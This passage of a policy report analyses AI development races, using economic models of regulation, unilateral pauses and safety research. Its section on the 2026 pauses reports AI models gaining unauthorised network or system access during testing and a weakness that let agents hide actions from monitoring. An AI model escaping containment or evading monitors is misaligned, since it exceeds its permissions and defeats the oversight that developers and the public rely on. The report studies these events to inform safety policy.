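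### How much of the danger comes from the prize?

Gan attributes the gap in risk between racing and the common rule to the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, which is the danger a laboratory adds but doesn't count. The share attributed to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. If speed first stops affecting the prize, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 points that the common rule removes, or 91 percent. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest for the prize then lowers it to 6 percent, so the prize accounts for 27 points, or 39 percent.

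As with difficulty and competition, the two causes interact, so the order matters. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as large a reduction in hazard to make up for any loss, including a worse chance at the prize. Counting all the danger lowers its hurdle from 8.25 to 2.75 percent, and ending the contest lowers it to 0.75 percent, so whichever change is made first gets more of the credit. Averaged over the two orders, the prize gets 65 percent of the credit.

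In principle, a government could remove a large part of the risk without limiting the speed of development, by charging laboratories in advance for the danger they add or by making the winner of the race share its profits.

Gan also repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. It removes 21 percentage points instead of 69, but that is still about 85 percent of the full-speed risk. The racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month. The prize accounts for 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second, an average of 44 percent.

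The prize matters less here because laboratories that face less danger need less reward to race. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, they would spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. At that level of risk, the hazard externality and ordinary impatience would be enough to explain the race.

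### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 75 percent chance that racing ends in catastrophe, the 18 months and the three companies from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals, which offered them "for the sake of example", so his model is not evidence for the 75 percent figure. He also assumes that competition makes laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research, and makes the prize just sensitive enough to speed to produce that result. If the prize were a quarter of what the laboratories stand to gain instead of half, with the same sensitivity, they would spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability research and the risk from racing would be 49 percent. The common rule would then reduce the risk by 43 percentage points instead of 69.

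Gan's estimate of how productive safety research is comes from the same example. The AI Futures Project guessed that government limits on risk could lower the 75 percent to around 40, and Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would do the same. The 47 percent for a rule with a 12-month time limit is therefore close to what he assumed. The 6 percent is much less certain because it extends that assumption to a delay of more than four years, though it changes little when he varies some of the other inputs. For example, the risk under the common rule stays between 4 and 10 percent if a full-speed takeoff lasts anywhere from 9 to 36 months.

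The laboratories in the model also choose one research share and keep it for the whole period, so unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can't slow down on the condition that their rivals do too. A 75 percent risk over 18 months is a hazard of about 0.92 a year. In the earlier illustration of Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing stops being an equilibrium at a far lower hazard. Laboratories that could observe and respond to one another might therefore achieve some of this restraint without a rule.

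Gan's common rule is the one that would be best for the three laboratories, because he leaves out everyone else's losses. A government that counted other people's lives would have reason to accept more delay. The study is a working paper by a single economist, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and then checked the output himself.

### What a rule could limit

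A research share is one of several things a government could regulate. The AI Futures Project describes four options and recommends starting with the simplest and moving towards better but more difficult ones.

| Rule | Example | What auditors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That nobody uses computing power to train or improve models |
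| Minimum shares | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What companies use their computing power for |
| Older AI for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models help with the research |
| Risk ceiling | At most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | The danger itself |

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk ceiling if governments can enforce it well, because it restricts companies only when they are creating danger. A company that found a safer way to build its systems could then move faster. But a limit of 1 percent a month would still allow a total risk of about 40 percent if three companies each stayed at the limit for 17 months. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, according to the AI Futures Project.

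The requirement to publish safety research is meant to stop companies from passing off capability research as safety work. A company that did so would have to give its competitors the results it had paid for. Gan considers the extreme case, in which every laboratory immediately publishes all its capability findings. Nobody could then get ahead, and in his model the laboratories would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. He adds that in practice publication takes time, laboratories would keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever was published.

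A rule with a 12-month time limit doesn't have to leave a 47 percent risk, either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that wants to keep the monthly hazard below roughly 1 percent without delaying any level of capability by more than a year. In Gan's plan, a laboratory first stops capability research and puts all its computing power into safety, then follows its original full-speed path, starting late. After a year its computing power has quadrupled, so it can keep up the original pace with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

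If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the plan leaves a risk of 8 percent. Customers would receive no services in the first two years and would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five. The regulator would also have to commit to the plan before knowing how productive safety research is. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, no plan can both keep the hazard below the ceiling and meet the deadline.

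### What existing rules limit

None of these limits appears in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
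- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

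Gan's model implies that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory still chooses its own research share and faces the same 8.3 percent hurdle. Audits could lower the risk by increasing safety effort, though in the model laboratories respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the gain. The signatories say it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. This would make the audits compulsory but still let each company decide how fast to develop AI. But OpenAI, one of the signatories, argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that governments should decide the pace of AI through democratic processes rather than leave it to any one laboratory.

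Existing laws also focus on how companies manage risk. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not limit how fast companies develop AI or set a maximum level of risk, although the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but each developer chooses its own danger thresholds. New York's RAISE Act also centres on safety plans and incident reports.

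Compulsory testing wouldn't necessarily limit risk either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework in which a government agency must evaluate each frontier model before release. The agency couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The rule would therefore hold back a company in a hurry only if the agency had enough staff to keep up.

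### When a safety rule does harm

Safety rules can also be too strict. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers can skip precautions to go faster, but then risk a setback that wipes out everything they have gained. In the model, s is the speed of a developer that skips precautions relative to a careful one, and p is the probability of a setback. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way.

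Two careful developers share the prize equally. Two careless ones also share it, and they reach it s times as fast, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Being careful is therefore better for both when 1 > (1 − p)s, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

But developers in the model imitate whoever is doing best, and a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one. If a developer is equally likely to face either kind of rival, being careful earns it half of the prize or nothing. Being careless earns it the whole prize or half, multiplied by s(1 − p). Careful behaviour spreads by itself only when

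p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes development 50 percent faster, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

| Chance of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What they do without regulation | Effect of requiring precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip them | Holds back useful innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Take precautions | Skip them | Makes developers better off |
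| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take them | Little or none |

Regulation helps in a wider range of cases when there are more developers, because it is more likely that at least one will skip precautions and win. Han and colleagues find that when the prize is far off, developers usually behave carefully already, and governments may even need to encourage risk-taking if setbacks are unlikely.

The first row of the table makes sense if a setback means a failed product, but not if it means human extinction, since few people would accept a 30 percent chance of extinction for a 50 percent gain in speed. The model counts only the developers' gains and losses, so it is a good argument against strict rules for ordinary AI products but a weak one against limiting the few systems that could cause a catastrophe.

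Han and his co-authors later compared ways of punishing unsafe developers. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing all unsafe behaviour could suppress useful innovation, but punishing only developers who broke a voluntary safety commitment avoided this problem. The White House Accord has voluntary commitments but no penalties for breaking them. Adding penalties would bring it closer to this design, though a developer could still avoid them by refusing to sign.

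### Would fewer laboratories do as well?

A government might instead try to weaken the race by reducing the number of competitors. In Gan's model, two laboratories face a hurdle of 5.0 percent a month and a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, while four face a hurdle of 10.6 percent and an 81 percent risk. Going from three laboratories to two would achieve about a third as much as the common rule.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, mentioned earlier, splitting an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though they expect the result to be bad for them. Dziuda's explanation matches the preemption model, in that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

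The number of firms also affects whether restricting computing power helps. Extra resources always bring powerful AI sooner. But when there are few firms, extra resources can also make it safer, because firms use some of them for safety. A cap on each company's total computing power could therefore make AI less safe in an industry with few firms. Gan's rule avoids this problem because it limits only the share that goes to capability research.

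Not all economists find that extra competitors add to the danger. In Polborn's model (*Competitively Irresponsible*, 2025), danger arises only if there are at least two competitors, but additional ones make everybody less reckless. The most reckless player there alone determines whether a given level of risk-taking can last. If that is right, removing an average competitor would achieve little, and a rule would have to bind the most reckless one.

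### Who would control the regulator?

A rule could also fail through *regulatory capture*, in which companies gain influence over the officials who regulate them. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to press risk assessors to judge their systems safe, and says it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this. Governments could abuse a risk ceiling too, by ordering harsh assessments of a company they dislike.

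Limits on computing power are harder to weaken under pressure because they are the same for every company and auditors can count chips more easily than they can estimate danger. But they also slow companies that have found a safe way to proceed. Governments therefore have to choose between targeting the danger accurately and resisting pressure, and the worse they expect their institutions to be, the stronger the case for a crude limit. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) emphasises giving regulators their own reasons to be reliable, such as government rewards or a reputation to protect.

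Some critics suspect that large AI companies ask for regulation because it would benefit them. Bueno de Mesquita offers a less sinister explanation, that common limits relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. That motive would still be self-interested, and it doesn't guarantee that the companies would propose the right limits. In Gan's model, the common rule is the pace that maximises the laboratories' combined payoff, with no weight on what their customers want.

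### Would a common rule break antitrust law?

Competitors who agree to delay better products may look like a cartel. Even the White House Accord, which doesn't limit speed, raises this concern because the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan points to US Justice Department guidance under which the department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal.

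Gan thinks the law should distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim to have shown that exempting the first kind would be harmless. His model has no prices, so he can't use it to tell whether customers would gain more from the computing power a slowdown frees for them than they would lose by waiting for better AI. If Congress imposed the limit, most of the legal difficulty would disappear, because companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement with one another, but the effect on customers would be the same.

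### What if a foreign rival keeps going?

A national law can't bind developers in other countries, so a US limit might let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project replies that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced research to steal. It estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan uses these estimates for his deadline.

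If those estimates are right, the United States could slow its own companies by up to a year without losing the lead. The AI Futures Project suggests choosing a limit that the country could maintain alone, then tightening it if China adopts similar rules and relaxing it if China speeds up. But in Gan's illustration, a common rule that has to end after a year's delay leaves the risk at 47 percent, unless laboratories also move far more of their computing power into safety. Reducing the risk to 6 percent would require the rule to last more than three years longer and foreign developers to follow it too.

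Companies might also move abroad to escape a strict law, as *Trust AI Regulation?* acknowledges. To discourage this, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and that countries without certified rules be barred from importing advanced chips. This would put pressure on countries that rely on imports, but much less on any country that could make comparable chips itself.

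## How much would one developer or one state achieve by halting alone?

A developer that fears the race can slow down without waiting for a common rule. Gan calculates what would happen if one of his three laboratories cut its research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the share that the common rule would set for all three. Its two rivals would cut theirs only to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. These figures, like his others, are illustrations.

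### One laboratory out of three

| Research share of the laboratory that slows down | Rivals' research share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three adopt its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Most of the reduction in risk comes from the laboratory's own slowdown. Each laboratory in the model produces a third of the industry's total hazard, so one that nearly stops removes almost a third of it even if nobody else reacts. That alone would lower the risk to 61 percent, according to Gan's formulas. The rivals' slower research accounts for the other 4 points of the reduction.

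The formulas also imply that the first laboratory to stop reduces the risk least. If the remaining laboratories stayed at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 61 percent when one nearly stopped, to 39 percent when two did and to 6 percent when all three did. One laboratory's halt is therefore worth much more if it leads others to stop.

Other models are less favourable to acting alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with a racing rival removes none of the danger by stopping. In the 2013 race model, the result depends on the number of teams. If one of two teams withdraws for good, the other has no reason to cut safety, and the risk falls to zero. But if the strongest of five teams withdraws, the second and third become the leading pair. When capabilities are public and spread evenly, the average gap between those two is the same as between the old leader and its runner-up,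 so the average risk doesn't change.

### When rivals would speed up

In Gan's model, when one of three equal laboratories withdraws, the other two gain a reason to slow down and a reason to speed up. Each one's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to about a half, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But a head start also matters more, because an extra month's lead now adds about 1.9 percentage points to a laboratory's chance of winning instead of 1.7.

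The outcome depends on how large the prize is compared with what each laboratory gains by avoiding a catastrophe, whether or not it wins. After a slight slowdown by one of N equal laboratories, the others slow down too if

prize / other gains > N(N − 2),

and they speed up if the ratio is smaller. So a *small* prize makes rivals speed up, because a better chance of winning it gives them little more to protect. With three laboratories the cutoff is 3, which is exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so the rivals would hardly react to a slight slowdown. With four it is 8, which makes the harmful reaction more likely in a crowded industry. A near-total halt is a bigger change, and for three laboratories the formulas then put the cutoff at about 1.

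Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. But the laboratories in his model can't make their restraint depend on what their rivals do, whereas real companies can, and had several opportunities to do so in 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first suspension followed the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in hacking. The company delayed Astra on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks.

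According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results.) It used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold after that.

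In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

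It is hard to say how much those 11 days improved safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

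Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and internal ones for a shorter time, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. For several weeks it also stopped using its higher-risk training environments, the tasks and simulated settings it uses for reinforcement learning. By 31 August most of this training had resumed with software that detects escape attempts, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or better software.

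Anthropic's later delay had no such trigger. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic may extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

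### Did rivals follow?

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disagreed in August about whether to pause. A few days before OpenAI announced its suspension, Anthropic said that the safeguards in its risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic had probably already suspended training environments by then, since that suspension lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of the month. Both companies stopped part of their training at about the same time, apparently without either copying the other.

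OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own, and it found three. This suggests that news of an accident can make a rival more careful even if news of a pause doesn't.

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He added that the AI companies had no formal agreement, so nothing prevented any of them from overtaking the others.

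When Anthropic announced its November delay, OpenAI responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans AI systems may become. The proposal supported restraint in principle but was not a second delay. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said its September suspension had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If so, its rivals had not slowed down enough to offset this. There is no clear sign that they sped up, but a company that did would have little reason to announce it.

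These cases are a poor test of how rivals respond to a unilateral halt. OpenAI announced its two-week suspension after it had ended, and Anthropic described its own when most of the training had resumed, so rivals couldn't respond until the pauses were over or mostly over. The November delay is a better test because rivals learned of it with at least a month to go, but any effect on their schedules might stay hidden for much longer.

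The pauses were also short. By Gan's formulas, if one of three racing laboratories took two extra weeks and the others didn't react, the risk would fall by about a third of a percentage point, and six weeks would lower it by about one point. A rival might reasonably ignore such a small change but respond to a year-long halt. Several companies also had serious incidents that summer, so companies that slowed down at the same time could have been responding to the incidents rather than to one another.

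### The case for stopping alone

A developer might stop because it refuses to help cause a catastrophe, even if somebody else would cause it anyway. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it by giving up human control of the future. In Gan's model, where the danger from each laboratory adds to the total, stopping also lowers the risk. But if only the leading system matters and a rival takes the lead at once, stopping may change who is responsible but not the outcome.

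A halt can also persuade rivals that a developer is serious about restraint, which would matter most in a trust game. But the halt has to set the developer back, since otherwise a developer that intended to race could halt too. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing that much time makes a developer's restraint more believable, provided that rivals can tell the delay is real.

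Stopping might also start an agreement, but an unconditional, permanent halt is a weak opening offer because rivals would already have its benefit and would gain nothing more from the halting developer by joining. A developer that stops for six weeks and offers to extend the pause if others stop too gives them a reason to respond, much like the conditional pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic distinguishes putting safety first inside one company from slowing the whole field, which it says requires verifiable coordination between government and industry.

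Even a pause that nobody joins can help set a standard. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the August suspension could guide later cases. She described pacing as developers giving themselves enough time, by choice or because they have to, to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than as a fixed delay. If one company shows what such a standard requires, a government can more easily impose it on the others.

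### The case against

The main objection to halting alone is that a less careful rival may win. Suppose the leading developer's system would carry a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and its closest rival's would carry 60 percent. If the leader stops for good and the rival continues as before, the risk doubles. The rival might become more careful if it had no competitors left, but it probably wouldn't if several remained. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause, though every developer can believe it is the careful one.

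A developer that stops may also lose influence. Its customers and investors may leave, its safety researchers may no longer have the most capable systems to study, and governments may stop asking for its advice. These losses could be severe after two years. They would be small after two weeks, but a halt that short also has little direct benefit.

However, a company that keeps racing can lose staff. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and its former head of mission alignment had already gone. Freedman expected how long such pauses last to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally. Either could make a company resume before it is safe.

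### A company's halt and a country's

If one company halts alone, its domestic competitors can hire its engineers and serve its customers, and will most likely take its place in the race. A government can prevent this by halting every company on its territory, but its halt would not bind companies in other countries.

A leading country may also be able to pause for longer than a leading company. Amodei says the top US companies are usually at most a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China and that this advantage is growing. If China's computing power doubled every six months, it would need about 20 months to reach the present US level. That is longer than the lead in models, so counting chips alone probably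 overstates how long the United States could pause and still keep its lead.

But a country that misjudges its rival may lose military power as well as business, and no higher authority would protect it if the rival used its advantage. Governments may therefore demand stronger assurances than companies would before accepting a long halt, even though governments could make better use of one.

### Racing first and slowing down later

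Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead suggests another strategy, which is to race now and slow down once ahead. In Gan's timetable, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a laboratory with a three-month lead could spend six months on that stage instead of three. The extra safety research would make any given system about 23 percent less dangerous, but the laboratory would also be exposed to the danger for longer.

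Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* give similar grounds for hope, since he puts the risk 15 percentage points lower if the leading company uses part of its lead for safety. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is a partial precedent, but it delayed only a release, and using a lead this way would also require a company to delay building stronger systems.

Rivals may react while the leader is building its lead. Suppose two developers would each reach dangerous systems in 24 months, and one of them races to get there in 18. If the other doesn't react, the leader can spend six months on safety and still finish first. Racing has moved that work to a stage where the leader has better systems to study. But if the rival speeds up too and would now arrive in 20 months, the leader has only two months to spend on safety, and both reach the dangerous stage earlier than they would have without the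 race.

The leader would also have to stop at the right time. It would need to recognise the danger and know how far behind its rivals were, even though they keep their best systems private. It would then have to delay when it was closest to winning, after years of rewarding its staff for speed.

### Is it safer to race than to let China win?

The forum author with the 60 and 45 percent estimates discussed earlier compared racing with not racing using a Monte Carlo model, which runs many simulations with randomly drawn inputs. To the author's surprise, racing came out better for the United States than not racing. Campaigning for an international project was better still if it had at least a 20 percent chance of success.

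The model used lower risks than the author's own, to represent a typical reader's views. Its average risk of catastrophe was 10 percent if the United States won a race, 20 percent if China won a race, and 15 percent if the United States didn't race and China won. By these figures, considering only catastrophe, racing is safer if the United States has more than an even chance of winning. With an 80 percent chance, for example, racing carries a 12 percent risk, compared with 15 percent for not racing.

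A commenter objected that the model gave China a 100 percent chance of finishing first if the United States didn't race. The commenter argued that each country speeds up when the other does, so China might well slow down if the United States did. The author accepted that the United States had intermediate options. It could slow down and still be more likely than not to finish first, or slow down in a way that led China to do the same.

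The objection can reverse the result. The model gives no risk for an American win without a race, but suppose it is 5 percent, so that not racing lowers the risk from an American win by five points, the same reduction as for a Chinese win. If a slower United States still had a 40 percent chance of finishing first, not racing would carry an 11 percent risk, slightly below the 12 percent for racing.

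More generally, let R be the number of points that racing adds to the risk whoever wins, and D the number of points by which a Chinese win is riskier than an American one. If racing raises the US chance of winning from q to w, it is safer only when

D × (w − q) > R.

With the figures above, R is 5 and D is 10, so racing has to raise the US chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points. The commenter built a separate model in which racing was bad, and had to use strained assumptions to reverse that result. Both models depend on guesses about these numbers, so neither can settle the question. The formula also leaves out what the winner would do with its power, which is the main reason many people want the United States to win.

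People with race-driven estimates should find this argument for racing especially hard to accept, because their R is large. Ben attributes 50 percentage points of risk to the race, and a halt by the United States alone would remove perhaps 20 of them. If racing raised the US chance of winning by 50 points, it would be the safer choice for Ben only if he thought a Chinese win was more than 40 points riskier than an American one.

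## How much would more technical safety research achieve?

Developers can do technical safety research without their rivals' agreement, and a large enough breakthrough would make even a race fairly safe. In the invented probabilities near the start of this report, making alignment easy lowered the risk from 60 to 5 percent even though developers kept racing. Most research achieves much less, and developers may use a modest gain in safety to go faster, just as a driver with better brakes might follow the car in front more closely. This is called *risk compensation*.

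### How much of the gain laboratories give back

The three racing laboratories in Gan's model spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety research. The table shows what happens if each has to spend 25 percent, or if the same research becomes more or less productive. Gan's formulas give the 46 percent in the last row. The numbers illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts.

| Safety research | Share of computing power racing laboratories put into capability | Risk if they kept that share at 50% | Risk after they respond | Risk under a common rule |
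|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% less productive | 95% | 86% | 89% | 7.4% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% more productive | 61% | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| Twice as productive | 95% | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |
| 25% of computing power instead of 5% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept the same speed. But another month's delay would then remove less risk, so the laboratories speed up, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the higher levels of productivity that Gan tests, this risk compensation cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction.

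Gan assumes that half of the laboratories' learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to safety. Devoting five times as much therefore makes them learn only 62 percent faster. This lowers the risk from racing to 53.6 percent, while a common rule lowers it to 5.8 percent without the extra safety research and to 4.1 percent with it. According to Gan's formulas, if the laboratories responded by racing as fast as they could, research alone would have to become between four and five times as productive to match the rule.

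Better research sometimes slows the race. In the top row, the laboratories also race as fast as they can, because they learn so little from research that waiting is hardly worthwhile. Raising research productivity from that level to the baseline slows them down, so the risk falls by 14 points, rather than the 11 it would fall if their speed didn't change.

The model probably exaggerates how much laboratories would speed up. In three of the five rows they stop serving customers altogether, which costs them nothing because Gan leaves out their revenue during the period. A real company needs that revenue to pay its bills. Some speeding up is also reasonable, since safer development justifies a faster pace. Even Gan's common rule becomes less strict when research improves.

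### When a safety advance makes disaster more likely

Compensation can also outweigh the original gain, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, two states compete for a strategic advantage while gradually learning to use a new technology safely. At each stage, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that fully masters the technology can use it without risk.

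Suppose two equally advanced states have not yet mastered it. Each use of the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, and safety research lowers the risk of the powerful version from 25 to 15 percent. The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model with the other values taken from Stafford and colleagues' main charts.

| Rivalry | Before the advance | After the advance |
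|---|---|---|
| Mild (enmity 0.3) | Both deploy the weaker version: 9% | Both deploy the powerful version: 16% |
| Bitter (enmity 0.6) | Both deploy the powerful version: 26% | Both deploy the powerful version: 16% |

The mild rivals had been holding the powerful version back, and the advance makes it just safe enough to tempt them to use it. Research would have to bring its risk below about 8 percent to leave them safer than they were at the start. The bitter rivals were already using the powerful version, so they can't respond by switching to a riskier one, and any improvement makes them safer.

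A safety advance therefore backfires only if competitors are still holding back their riskiest systems and the advance is too small to make those systems reasonably safe. The weaker version also has to be fairly safe and moderately effective, or the states would have no good reason to settle for it. Stafford and colleagues also assume that rivals reach the safest stable outcome available. In the mild case, both states might instead deploy the powerful version from the start because each expects the other to. The advance would then lower the risk from 26 to 16 percent.

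Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back partly for fear of accidentally killing civilians or escalating a crisis. A partial safety improvement might persuade governments to use these weapons while they are still quite dangerous. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results are good enough to reduce the danger substantially. Researchers could also make a less powerful system safer, so that states choose it over the riskier one.

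AI companies held back some models in 2026, which they could release if safeguards improved a little. But someone who thinks companies are already racing at close to full speed should worry less that they will respond to better safety research by taking more risks. In Gan's model, laboratories offset a smaller share of the safety gain when the productivity of safety research doubles than when it rises by half, because they run out of computing power to move into capability research.

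### Reducing the danger or reducing the cost of safety

So far, the research has made a given pace of development less dangerous. Other research makes precautions easier to take, which can have the opposite effect on the race.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms shows the difference. In the earlier illustration, with safety advancing at half of full speed, pacing was an equilibrium only when the yearly hazard was above 0.02, and racing only when it was below 0.05. Suppose the hazard is 0.06 and the firms are pacing along the threshold, where there is no danger. Better containment cuts the hazard to 0.015. Pacing is then no longer an equilibrium, so the firms start to race, and the chance of disaster over ten years rises from zero to 14 percent.

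Now suppose the hazard is 0.03, where the firms might race or pace, and research raises the speed of safety progress from half to three quarters of full speed. Firms give up less by pacing because they don't have to slow down as much. The two cutoffs fall to 0.01 and 0.025, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In this model, faster safety progress can make pacing easier to sustain and never makes it harder, but it doesn't guarantee pacing. At a hazard of 0.02, pacing and racing would both still be possible after the improvement. If danger grows in proportion to how far capability is above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed. Racing is also less dangerous in that case, because a racing firm pulls ahead of safety only slowly. The model leaves out the possibility that firms would spend less on safety when outside researchers spend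 more.

Researchers use the term *safety tax* for the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. Lowering it also helps in the 2013 race model. If precautions slow a team down half as much, a lead of 0.2 is worth as much as a lead of 0.4 was before. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader then chooses complete safety, whereas before it accepted a 50 percent chance of disaster. But if the two teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions until they cause no slowdown.

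OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 percent to its use of computing power, and reducing that is a practical goal for technical safety research. If better methods cut it to 2 percent, a rival would gain very little by skipping the monitoring. Based on their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han similarly recommend making safe development "strategically viable even under competitive pressure".

### Why cheaper computing power is a poor substitute

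A government might hope to help by making computing power cheaper, since developers could then afford more safety work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show why this could fail. Developers in their model buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can make its system harder to keep safe:

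odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (safety computing power)^α / (performance)^θ

performance = B × (performance computing power)^β

A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with computing power. θ, the safety tax, measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance improves. It can be negative if customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

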